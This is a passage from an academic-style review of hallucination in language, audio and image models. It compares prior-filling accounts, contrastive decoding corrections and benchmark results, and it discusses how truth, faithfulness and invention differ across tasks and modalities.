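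The evidence for this is thin. The analysis covered 50 questions, and the model got only 10 of them wrong. When a model gives a wrong answer, some part of it must have favoured that answer. The measurement shows which part did, but not that expectations about language were the reason. Asking the same questions without the image would have been a more direct check.

Weakening the blocks did not help consistently either. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%. On the hardest questions about objects, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 85.2% on one set of images but fell from 80.4% to 79.5% on another and from 81.5% to 81.1% on a third.

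Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They showed five models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object in the picture was or what colour such an object usually is. The models answered at least 86% of the questions about the picture correctly. When asked for the usual colour, they often gave the colour in the picture instead, and their accuracy fell from over 90% with normal images to between 18% and 56% with recoloured ones.

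To find out why, the researchers switched off fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), mostly in the second half of the network, and retested the model on the images for which it had answered both questions correctly. Between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual colour then changed to the colour in the picture, while at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. Switching off feed-forward blocks usually had a weaker effect. So these models follow the image by default, and their use of stored knowledge depends on a small set of components.

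Those figures may overstate the asymmetry. The researchers chose the heads by comparing two questions about the same image. When they instead compared two images with the same question, switching off the chosen heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture.

Both sets of results can be right, because a colour that covers a whole strawberry is stronger evidence than a small object in a cluttered scene, but neither study compared the two in the same models. The strawberry errors are also the reverse of those the prior-filling account describes, because the user asks for stored knowledge and the model reports what the image shows. An account in which the prior always outweighs the image would not predict them.

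Researchers can directly measure how much a machine translation depends on its source. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) calculated how much of the influence on each translation came from the source sentence and how much from the words already written. A low contribution from the source was a good sign that the translation was unrelated to the original, and using it doubled their accuracy in detecting the most severe hallucinations.

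This supports the idea that a detached translation comes from what the model has learned about how sentences generally look. The model had the source sentence in every case, which points to conflict. But a model that has never learned to translate a certain kind of sentence would also make little use of the source, and that would be closer to a gap.

### Can stored facts count as evidence?

When a language model answers from memory, nobody can blur or crop the evidence. The account still applies if facts stored in the weights count as evidence. That assumption is reasonable up to a point, because a model has evidence for a fact that appeared thousands of times in its training data and none for a fact that never appeared.

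But this can make the account fit anything. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a battle. If nobody can get it to give the right year, we can say that the evidence was missing and call the error a gap. If it gives the right year when somebody rephrases the question, we can say that the evidence was there but the prior overrode it, and call the error a conflict. The account fits either result, so the error doesn't help us test whether the account is true.

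To avoid this, researchers need to measure the stored evidence separately from whether the answer is right. They could count how often a fact appears in the training data, or examine how the model processes the name in the question before it answers.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Aparin and colleagues used on Whisper, to study a language model. They found directions in its activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about the athlete or film in a question. Changing the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions it could answer, or invent details in response to questions it would otherwise have declined. The directions were found in the model before it was trained as a chatbot, so the later training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

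Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appeared to decline to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed that default. It answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about an invented person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he did not write. His name probably activated those features and suppressed the default, even though the model could not recall his papers.

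These signals give the account the independent measure it needs, since researchers can read them before the model answers. They also show that the account leaves out whether the model classifies a question as one it can answer. A model may lack the requested fact about a famous person just as completely as it lacks facts about an invented one, yet it is more likely to make something up about the famous person because it classifies that question as answerable. This classification depends partly on how developers trained the model, as the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues also suggest.

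### Missing facts and unused facts

Kim and colleagues propose a rewording test that concerns the fact itself. An error is a semantic illusion if some rewording corrects it, and a confabulation if none does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a medical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in their memory.

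They asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions from two public collections, without giving them any documents to consult. They asked each question in up to 30 rewordings, with several instructions and five ways of choosing tokens. If none of the answers was correct but the model expressed doubt at least once, they classed the case as expressed uncertainty rather than confabulation.

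They then repeated the classification with one more instruction, which invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure. Among the questions that the models first got wrong, the shares were:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Also invite "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues had filtered the questions, so these proportions would not hold in ordinary use, and the change between the two rows is more informative. With the invitation, most of the confabulations became expressed uncertainty, while the share of illusions hardly changed. So in many apparent gaps, the model can indicate that it does not know, but does not when the instructions ask only for an answer. This fits the distinction between a correct inference and a bad report.

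However, the classification rules make the change look larger than it is. A single "I don't know" among dozens of answers moves a question out of the confabulation column, so the table does not show that the models reliably admit ignorance when invited to.

The share of illusions is also hard to interpret, because each rewording gives a model another chance at a lucky guess. If its guesses are independent and right 2% of the time, it has an 18% chance of getting at least one right in 10 attempts, and a 45% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings do not make the right answer more likely, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses. As they point out, further rewordings can only turn confabulations into illusions, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the models cannot reach the fact.

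Not every illusion is a clear conflict, either. On the typical illusion, the model succeeds with at most 17% of rewordings, which suggests that it stores the fact only weakly. A weakly stored fact is more like a faint recording than a clear one, and the model will often give the expected answer even if it weighs that answer and the fact correctly. Researchers can ask people whether the evidence in a picture is clear, but the strength of a fact in the weights may depend on how one asks for it, so the difference between a gap and a conflict becomes a matter of degree.

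The account makes a firmer prediction about confabulations. If they are gaps, supplying the missing fact should correct them. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of them, while other kinds of method corrected almost none. That supports the account, but 20% is low for methods meant to supply exactly what is missing. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the missing fact. Alternatively, the material contained the fact but the model did not use it, in which case the remaining errors would include conflicts with a source. Checking the added material for the right answer would show which explanation is correct.

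## Does the same correction work in every modality?

If hallucinations in every modality come from a prior that outweighs the evidence, giving the evidence more weight should reduce them everywhere. Contrastive decoding attempts this without retraining the model. The program makes two predictions, one with the evidence and one with the evidence removed or degraded, and then scores each possible output:

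score = (1 + a) · log p(output | evidence) − a · log p(output | evidence removed or degraded)

The strength, a, is often 1. Setting it to 0 gives the model's ordinary prediction.

### One formula for text, sound and pictures

In the text version, context-aware decoding, the evidence is a document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, the language model LLaMA still answered "two", partly because its training data were out of date. With invented probabilities for the two words, the correction works like this:

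| Answer | With the document | Without it | Corrected, a = 0.5 | Corrected, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 60% | 90% | 38% | 20% |
| "three" | 40% | 10% | 62% | 80% |

For a = 1, the score amounts to squaring the first probability and dividing by the second. That gives 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 for "two" and 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6 for "three", or 20% and 80% of the total. "Three" scores higher because the document made it four times as probable.

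If the second prediction equals the model's prior, the correction multiplies w, the weight of the evidence in Bayes' rule, by 1 + a. With a = 1, a model that gave the evidence half its proper weight now weights it correctly, but a model that already weighted it correctly now gives it twice its proper weight. Extra weight on the evidence should help with conflicts but not with gaps.

The results of Shi and colleagues mostly fit this. They used questions with supporting documents in which other researchers had replaced the correct name with a random one. The random name counted as the right answer. With a = 1, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, which already followed documents well, gained much less (73.0% to 77.1%), and its accuracy on the unaltered documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's training on those questions.

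Both their test and the method favor answers that are faithful to the document, even when the document is false. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, the date may be the word in the answer that depends most on the passage. Raising its score makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual.

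The same formula appears in other modalities, with something different missing from the second prediction:

| Method | Output | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | text | without the document |
| Visual contrastive decoding | text about an image | with noise added to the image |
| Audio-aware decoding | text about a recording | without the recording, or with silence in its place |
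| Classifier-free guidance | an image | without the prompt or label |

An absurd word can get a high score if its probability without the evidence is very small. If the evidence raises a word from 0.001% to 1%, that word scores higher at a = 1 than one raised from 80% to 90%. Many versions therefore exclude any word less than a tenth as probable as the most probable word. Plain contrastive decoding cut synthesised vowels short for a similar reason.

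The image version is the oldest of the four. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one diffusion network to work with or without a label by randomly removing the label during training. At each step of generating an image, the program multiplies the noise estimate made with the label by 1 + a and subtracts a times the estimate made without it. Both estimates contain errors, so the result only approximates the formula for probabilities.

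Guidance makes pictures match their prompts better but reduces their variety. Suppose pictures differ in a single quantity, which has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 for pictures that fit the prompt, and mean 0 and variance 2 for pictures in general. At a = 1, the formula gives a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67; at a = 3, it gives 1.6 and 0.4. The pictures become more alike and move further from the general average than real examples do. Ho and Salimans show the same effect with three classes of points, each of which shrinks and moves away from the others as guidance gets stronger. In a similar experiment in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), guidance removed outliers but crowded the samples into the centre of the data. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off between variety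 and fidelity and applies guidance to models that generate text by diffusion.

The success of guidance is therefore weak evidence that image models give prompts too little weight. Ho and Salimans wanted to improve the quality of individual pictures, and removing outliers does that whether or not the model neglected the prompt. Some outliers may be misfits, such as a hand with seven fingers, which have nothing to do with weak or neglected evidence.

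### Tests on models that listen

Audio-language models use words to answer questions about recordings. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare corrections from different fields. It has 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds, and each question is designed to make the model invent something. Half ask about the recording itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half ask for related facts about the world, sometimes citing a book that does not exist. An AI judge decided whether each answer contained unsupported claims. It agreed with human annotators on 90.1% of the responses they had labelled.

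They tried four methods on eight openly available models:

| Method | Field of origin | Second prediction | Models with fewer hallucinations | Change in hallucination rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-aware decoding | audio | no recording | 8 of 8 | −18.8 to −0.2 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | images | noisy recording | 5 of 8 | −5.3 to +2.2 |
| DoLa | text | an earlier layer of the model | 4 of 8 | −5.1 to +2.5 |
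| Minimal test-time intervention | text | an added instruction to ignore the audio, used only at uncertain steps | 1 of 8 | −0.4 to +7.0 |

Corrections can work outside the field they come from. Context-aware decoding, the simplest of the text methods, transferred well to audio as audio-aware decoding, which is essentially the same method with a recording in place of a document. The two text methods that did badly never remove the recording. DoLa compares layers that have all received it, and the other method instructs the model to ignore the audio, which may not work.

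Even audio-aware decoding did not have the same effect on every kind of sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it reduced the rate of hallucinations about the content of speech from 37.2% to 25.2% but increased the rate for other sounds from 50.6% to 64.4%. The model's overall hallucination rate hardly changed.

Some of the improvements are also hard to explain as the result of giving the evidence more weight. On questions that cited invented sources, the hallucination rate of the model Kimi-Audio fell from 56.0% to 28.3%, although no recording contains evidence about whether a book exists. The judge accepts a refusal as a good answer, so the correction may just have made the model more cautious. Soi and colleagues also added an instruction to focus on the audio whenever they used this method. They apparently didn't add it to the uncorrected baseline, so the instruction may account for part of the gain.

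Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, examined which errors the correction removes. On multiple-choice questions about animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages, audio-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 69.6% to 82.7%. Most of the gain came from questions about emotion and gender, where the uncorrected model's errors were usually false claims that it had received no audio, guesses, or refusals to answer. Across all their tests, the two best methods corrected 41.2% of the false claims about missing audio and 34.2% of the guesses and refusals, but only about a fifth of the confident wrong answers.

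The reason seems to be that a model without a recording tends to begin its answer with "Hmm" or "Sorry". Subtracting the prediction made without a recording makes such openings less likely, so the model answers more directly. This is useful, but the formula is supposed to subtract what the model has learned about the content of typical recordings, and here it mostly subtracts the model's response to a missing recording.

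### Why one model gained 11 points and another none

Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, asked models whether a particular sound was present in a recording and examined the "yes" answers. Only 57.1% of 4,355 such answers from Qwen2-Audio were correct. Contrasting them with the answers the model gave without any recording raised accuracy to 68.2%. The correction fixed 40.7% of the hallucinations (about 760) but made 11.1% of the correct answers (about 276) wrong.

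Without a recording, Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" an average probability of about 93%, almost regardless of whether the sound was present in the withheld recording. The model therefore seems to have a strong prior toward "yes". Replacing the recording with silence also supports this, since only 10.8% of the model's correct "yes" answers then changed to "no".

However, a prior that hardly varies from question to question makes the correction nearly equivalent to raising the threshold for answering "yes". With a prior of 93% and a = 1, the corrected answer is "yes" only if the original probability of "yes" was above about 78%, instead of 50%. A fixed higher threshold could probably have produced most of the 11-point gain without a second prediction.

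The same correction did not improve Audio Flamingo 3's results. This model answered "yes" to only 11.0% of the questions, and 93.0% of those answers were right. All of its correct "yes" answers changed to "no" when silence replaced the recording, so it depended on the audio far more than Qwen2-Audio did. The account predicts little benefit for such a model, but this test could hardly have detected any because it left out the "no" answers, where any improvement would have been. Without a recording, the model gives "yes" a probability near zero, so subtracting that prediction makes "yes" more likely and leaves existing "yes" answers unchanged.

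The three studies overlap enough to compare the same models when the second prediction has no recording:

| Model | Lin and colleagues: gain in accuracy | Soi and colleagues: drop in hallucination rate | Khalooei and Sabokrou: gain in accuracy of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | not tested | 4.6 points | 11.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.6 points | 15.3 points | 0.0 points |

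The ranking of the models depends on the test. Audio Flamingo 3 gained nothing when it had to say whether a sound was present, but it gained a great deal when questions contained false suggestions. On another set of multiple-choice questions, Lin and colleagues found that its score fell slightly, from 75.0% to 73.9%. Whether a model fails to use its evidence therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the model.

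These comparisons leave out the strongest commercial models because the correction needs the probability of every candidate word, which their providers generally do not supply. Soi and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash without any correction, and it gave hallucinated answers to 36.5% of their questions.

### Are the gains real?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that, for models that describe images, the gains from contrastive decoding have little to do with the contrast. They tested one method that adds noise to the image, one that adds a misleading instruction, and one, called SID, that keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

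Their first objection concerns the baseline. Earlier studies compared contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling, but the rule that excludes improbable words already makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues separated these effects by having three models describe 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mentioned an absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
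|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noisy-image contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID contrast | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Exclusion rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best for every model, with half the computation of running the model twice. For two of the models, the exclusion rule on its own also did better than either contrast. The researchers then replaced the contrast with random numbers of a similar size. On LLaVA, the rate was 51.4% with the random numbers and 57.2% with the noisy-image contrast they replaced.

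Their second objection is that the correction does not specifically target hallucinations. On yes-or-no questions about objects, it should lower the probability of "yes" when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present. Instead, the noisy-image contrast made "yes" more likely in 96.5% of LLaVA's hallucinated answers, by almost as much as in its correct ones. Adding one fixed number to the score for every question achieved 86.86% accuracy, better than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues found that even with a degraded image, the model's activations contained much of the information about whether the object was there, so the correction likely failed because the subtraction removed evidence along with the prior.

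This is a serious criticism of methods that only degrade the evidence. It applies less clearly to methods that remove the evidence completely, which Bendre and colleagues did not test. They also examined the internal workings of only one fairly old model. Greedy decoding cannot explain the gains that Lin and colleagues found, since their baseline was already greedy, and it cannot explain the gains in six of the eight models in *MISHAP-Bench*. Shi and colleagues also used greedy decoding as the baseline for the altered documents, though not for summaries. The fixed number is a bigger problem for the audio results, because the correction that gained 11 points on Qwen2-Audio was close to a fixed number.

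A correction can thus reduce hallucinations even if the prior didn't cause them. It may instead have made the model less ready to say yes, less inclined to refuse or less random in its choice of words. A correction would be good evidence for the account if it changed wrong answers much more than right ones and also beat greedy decoding, random numbers and the best fixed adjustment. The results with altered documents come closest, because each document named a different answer, which no fixed adjustment could have supplied. A failed correction is equally ambiguous, because the account predicts failure when the evidence is missing or the model already weighs it properly.

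### Drawing a poster and describing it

Comparisons between modalities usually involve different models, so a difference could come from the model rather than the modality. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, avoided this by asking one model, ChatGPT-5, for the same information as an image and as text. They asked it to draw each of nine famous film posters from memory and, in a separate conversation, to describe the poster in words. They graded both against the same list of requirements, which another AI model drafted and the researchers checked.

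The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements and the pictures about 6%. For *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, the picture met 16 of 17 requirements. The description put a wand in Harry's hand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, even though the prompt asked the model not to mention anything that was not there. Invented characters and objects appeared only in the descriptions.

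The drawing shows that information about who was on the poster was stored somewhere in the system. Taken alone, the description looks like a clear case of prior-filling, in which the model apparently did not know who was on the poster and so named characters one would expect on a Harry Potter poster. Calling the error a gap ignores the stored information, and calling it a conflict suggests that the information was available when the model wrote the text but was overridden by the prior, which nobody has shown.

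There are reasons not to read too much into the size of the difference. Aerni and colleagues chose posters that the model had memorised well, and when it produced several drawings, they kept the most accurate. They also tested other image generators, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok, but excluded those models because they could not reproduce the posters at all. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design. If GPT-5 passes drawing requests to a partly separate model, the words and the picture may rely on different memories.

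Their experiments with two smaller open models address this last problem. They trained the models to draw 600 invented people from their names and updated only each system's language model, so whatever the models learned about the faces was stored in the same weights that generate text. Both models then drew the faces accurately, but they did barely better than guessing when asked to choose a person's eye colour, hair or accessories from a list.

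In another experiment, made-up words stood for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models could draw combinations that were not in their training data, so they had not just memorised whole pictures. One of them, Janus-Pro, put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked in text what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Aerni and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data. Web pages often show a film's title next to its poster but seldom next to a written description of the poster, so a model trains much more on going from the title to the picture than to a description. They compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?"

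An explanation based only on priors and evidence therefore also needs to consider whether the model can use the evidence in the kind of output the user asked for. If we define evidence as only what the text-writing process can use, the poster error becomes an ordinary gap in the evidence. That describes how the wrong characters got into the text, but it doesn't explain why the same stored information can guide a drawing and not a sentence.

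Contrastive decoding would probably not help here and might do harm. The title is the only evidence in the prompt, and it makes "Snape" far more probable than it would be without the title, so the correction would raise the score of the invented character. Asking ChatGPT-5 to visualise the poster before describing it did not solve the problem. Aerni and colleagues think models may need to produce an actual picture as part of their reasoning, which would let the model read the details from the picture instead of recalling them in words.

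## Do truth, source and realism mean the same thing in each modality?

Aerni and colleagues could grade drawings and descriptions of film posters against the same list because the posters exist and anyone can look at them. Most of what generative models produce has no comparable object to check it against. What an output has to match depends on the task, and if these standards differ enough, calling every mismatch a hallucination may group together errors with little in common.

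### What an output has to match

Speech is the simplest case, since somebody said certain words and the transcript should contain them. Transcribers follow slightly different conventions, so "um, I, I think so" and "I think so" can both be correct transcripts of the same speech, but no convention allows a transcript to include a sentence that nobody said.

A damaged photograph also had one original, but often nobody has it any more. Researchers therefore damage good pictures themselves, so that they can compute the error in the restored version. Restoring a real surveillance frame can also introduce errors, but nobody can compute them without the original. Facts about the world determine the answer to a factual question. A request for a picture of a dragon in a library has no original, and two pictures with quite different dragons can both be right.

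If a dragon has no true colour, a green dragon can't be a mistake, and measures such as distance from the original can't be applied. This looks like a serious obstacle to using one concept of hallucination for text, speech and images.

Some people have gone further. The art historian Ernst Gombrich thought it made no more sense to call a picture true or false than to call a statement red or green. *Truth and Truthfulness in Painting* quotes him and disagrees. It argues that a painting is true in a given respect if its subject is the way the painting represents it, and false if it isn't. Lawrence's portrait of the Duke of Wellington can therefore be less truthful than Goya's. Grzankowski (2015), in *Pictures have propositional content*, likewise argues that pictures have the kind of content that philosophers usually associate with sentences. If that is right, a restored image that gives a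 blue-eyed man brown eyes is wrong in the same way as the sentence "his eyes were brown".

A short story about a dragon, like a picture of one, has no original to match. Text, sound and pictures each include tasks with something to match and tasks without. Ground truth therefore does differ, but more between tasks than between modalities.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of task a case involves. PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025) reports that officers in Goodyear interviewed a witness, made a basic sketch, and had ChatGPT turn it into something like a photograph. No original picture existed, so the case resembles the dragon example. But the suspect is a real person, so the shape of the eyebrows in the image is right or wrong even if neither the witness nor the sketch settled it. The police added a disclaimer that the image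 "does not depict a real person", but they presumably released it so that somebody would recognise the suspect.

### Sources that settle some things and not others

A recording determines nearly everything its transcript should contain. When a model answers a question from memory, there is no source, so the answer can't be judged by its faithfulness to one. Summaries fall between these cases, and they show most clearly how faithfulness differs from factuality.

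Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news report in which a "Mr Juncker" speaks to the European Parliament about asylum seekers. A program's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The report contained neither the title nor the first name, so the summary is, strictly, not faithful to it. The summary is still factual because both details were correct, and they would help a reader who had never heard of him.

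A true statement can contradict its source, as does the reply that Sherlock Holmes has no real address. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), the source passage states that water has a smell, but the output states that water is odorless.

True additions are fairly common. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries from one program. About 68% followed from the article, 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were additions that were false or that nobody could confirm, and 1.9% misused something in the article. Just over half of the additions were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that over 90% were wrong. Cao and colleagues counted single items and Maynez and colleagues counted whole passages, but differences between the programs probably matter too. In the Maynez study, 6.6% of the hallucinations from a system with broad pretraining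 were true, against 2.2% for a system without it.

The prior-filling account doesn't by itself determine whether an addition is an error. The prior presumably supplied "Jean-Claude" because that name usually comes before "Juncker", and it would supply an invented first name for a less famous politician in the same way. A better prior makes more of these additions true without making any of them faithful to the source.

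Cao and colleagues also built a detector that compares an item's probability with and without the article and checks whether the item appears in it. That check alone was nearly as accurate as the full method at spotting hallucinated items (92.9% against 93.1%), but less accurate at spotting false ones (81.3% against 91.0%). The 91.0% is less impressive than it looks, since about 85% of the items were true and a program that always answered "true" would have scored about 85%. The contrast still makes sense, because one can mostly judge faithfulness from the source but needs outside knowledge to judge truth.

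Researchers don't use "factuality" and "faithfulness" consistently. Ji and colleagues mention work that treats the source as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the many overlapping classifications as a sign that the field is still working out its categories.

One could keep a single concept by treating a source as one kind of evidence and defining a hallucination as anything that goes beyond the evidence the task allows. That is reasonable, but someone would then have to specify what evidence the task allows.

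### Paris and Thailand

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had to do this for people who marked hallucinations in answers about photographs. Their guidelines define a hallucination as content that the image does not support, including anything "more specific than it should be". But annotators may use common knowledge to interpret what they see:

- "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.
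- "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach.
- "The man is a teacher" is a hallucination unless the picture makes it very clear, for example because he is standing in front of a class.
- "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the picture shows, say, a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

Nobody can literally see Paris or a lost job in these pictures. "Paris" and "Thailand" both depend on what the model has learned about the world, so the prior contributes to the acceptable answer as well as to the forbidden one. What differs is how far the picture narrows the possibilities. Suppose a tenth of all photographs of tropical beaches come from Thailand and this one has no distinguishing feature. Then "Thailand" has a 10% chance of being right. With the Eiffel Tower in view, "Paris" might have 99%, the remainder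 allowing for replicas. A plausible inference and a fabrication are then two ends of one scale, and the guidelines don't set a threshold between them. (It would be hard to set one that annotators could apply.)

The beach may really be in Thailand, of course. Annotators should mark the claim anyway, because the test is support and not truth.

Hedged claims are awkward to annotate. Mickus and colleagues call expressions of uncertainty desirable and tell annotators not to mark them as hallucinations. But under their detailed instructions, annotators leave a phrase such as "it might be" unmarked and then judge whether the image supports the claim that follows. Read literally, these instructions require a mark on "Thailand" in "it might be Thailand" if the image doesn't support that claim. That seems too strict, since a 10% chance is a good reason to say "might".

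Three annotators judged each answer, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement on whether a randomly chosen answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, with two annotators differing about 30% of the time. Agreement was 0.57 for answers in which human writers had deliberately inserted a mistake that had to be discoverable from the image alone, with two annotators differing a little over 20% of the time. All three annotators objected to one model's answer that a black sheep was grazing, but one marked four short passages and another marked the entire answer.

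These people disagreed about what the evidence supported, even though they had it in front of them along with several pages of rules. Some of the disagreement surely comes from carelessness, but a source that is only part of the standard also leaves more to judgment than a recording does.

### Invention that people ask for

A speech synthesiser has to invent details of delivery that the written text doesn't specify. Given the sentence "Maria paid for dinner", it must choose what to stress, and stress on "Maria" suggests that somebody had named another person. The program can't avoid the choice, because a monotone is also a way of reading. Nobody minds this in an audiobook, but the stress could matter if the program is reading a witness's written statement aloud in court.

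Novels and illustrations are largely invented, and users want them to be. Restoring photographs for viewing is a milder case. The genealogy company MyHeritage describes its photo enhancer as inferring what the original faces "may have looked like". Customers want a sharp face, but Cohen and colleagues proved that gaining sharpness means losing accuracy. Invented images can also be useful when nobody looks at them. Chen and colleagues note that image researchers have used hallucination to produce new samples and to help models generalise.

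The same behaviour can therefore be the goal of one task and a defect in another, which is the best argument against a single concept. The loose connection between realism and truth strengthens that argument. Realism is agreement with what viewers expect, and their expectations can be wrong. Hyska's *The politics of past and future* retells how the painter Meissonier reacted to Eadweard Muybridge's photographs of a galloping horse, taken in the 1870s. He suspected at first that somebody had removed a picture, because the position he had often painted was missing. His horses had looked right to him for thirty years. A program trained on his paintings would restore a blurred horse to a convincing pose that horses never adopt, which is a misfit in the same sense as extra fingers.

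Permission to invent always has limits, however. A speech synthesiser may choose the intonation but not the words. An image generator may choose the wallpaper in a room, but if the user asked for an oval clock, the clock should be oval. A text generator may invent a novel's heroine but shouldn't accidentally change her name halfway through. One could therefore call an invention a hallucination only if it exceeds what the task permits. The table shows how much that definition depends on the task.

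| Task | Standard of truth | Source | Invention allowed | Form of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | the words spoken | recording, nearly the whole standard | punctuation | empty transcript, "unclear" |
| Summarising | the document, sometimes also the world | document, whole or partial | wording, perhaps true background | leave the point out |
| Answering from memory | the world | none | wording | "I don't know" |
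| Describing a photograph | the scene | photograph, partial | inferences it makes very likely | a vaguer description |
| Restoring a face for viewing | the original face | damaged image, partial | plausible detail | leave the area blurred |
| Restoring a face for identification | the original face | damaged image, partial | none | leave it blurred or mark it as unknown |
| Reading a text aloud | the text, for the words | text, partial | pace, melody, often the voice | stop and flag the passage |
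| Drawing from a prompt | the prompt | prompt, partial | whatever the prompt leaves open | ask the user |
| Writing fiction | the instructions and the story so far | prompt, partial | nearly everything | rarely needed |

Only in the last column does the modality itself make a difference. "I don't know" is a sentence, so a language model can abstain in the medium it answers in. A picture has no colour that means "unknown". A viewer may take a grey patch for a grey wall and a blurred cheek for smooth skin, so a picture usually needs a caption or a marked outline to show what it leaves open. Negation causes similar trouble, because a sentence can deny that there is a bench, while a picture without a bench just doesn't show one. Grzankowski defends his view of pictures against an argument from negation, but even if he succeeds, the practical problem for abstention remains.

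### Does a hallucination have to be a report?

One could count an output as a hallucination only if somebody offers it or takes it as a report of how things are, instead of listing what each task permits. A transcript is offered as a report, but a novel and the melody of a synthetic voice are not. This rule would separate most of the cases above, provided that pictures can be reports too.

Philosophers define assertion as putting something forward as true. Many hold that liars must say something they believe to be false, and saying something seems to require words. *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) uses a newspaper front page to argue that pictures can lie too. In August 1997, *The Mirror* printed an edited photograph in which Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed appeared to be about to kiss. In the unedited version, Fayed was facing an entirely different direction.

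The argument depends on what the Mirror could have denied. Suppose Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party, and he replies that he has to work late. This is true, but he plans to go afterwards. If Anne later accuses him of lying, he can answer that he never claimed he wasn't going. The Mirror could not give that answer, because printing the picture committed it to the claim that the two had faced each other. On this view, lying means committing oneself to something one believes to be false, and one can do that with a picture as well as with a sentence. An unedited photograph of two people facing each other might mislead readers into thinking that they were talking, but the publisher could still deny having claimed it.

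If pictures can assert, the report condition applies to every modality. But a false report need not contain anything invented. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) argue that people can make false assertions with accurate, unedited pictures. Somebody might send last year's photograph of a crowded square as if it showed today's protest. A fantasy portrait, on the other hand, may be entirely invented and report nothing. Being a report can therefore be at most one part of a definition of hallucination.

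Hyska adds a distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice that helps explain why realistic detail is so persuasive. Telling someone something depends on their recognising what you want to convey and on some trust, while showing them something depends on evidence that would convince them without that trust. In Grice's example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, so she doesn't need to take his word that John is dead. A drawing of your brother's red hair only tells me that it is red, because you could have drawn it any colour. Photographs have been able to show things because people assumed that one person couldn't easily fabricate them.

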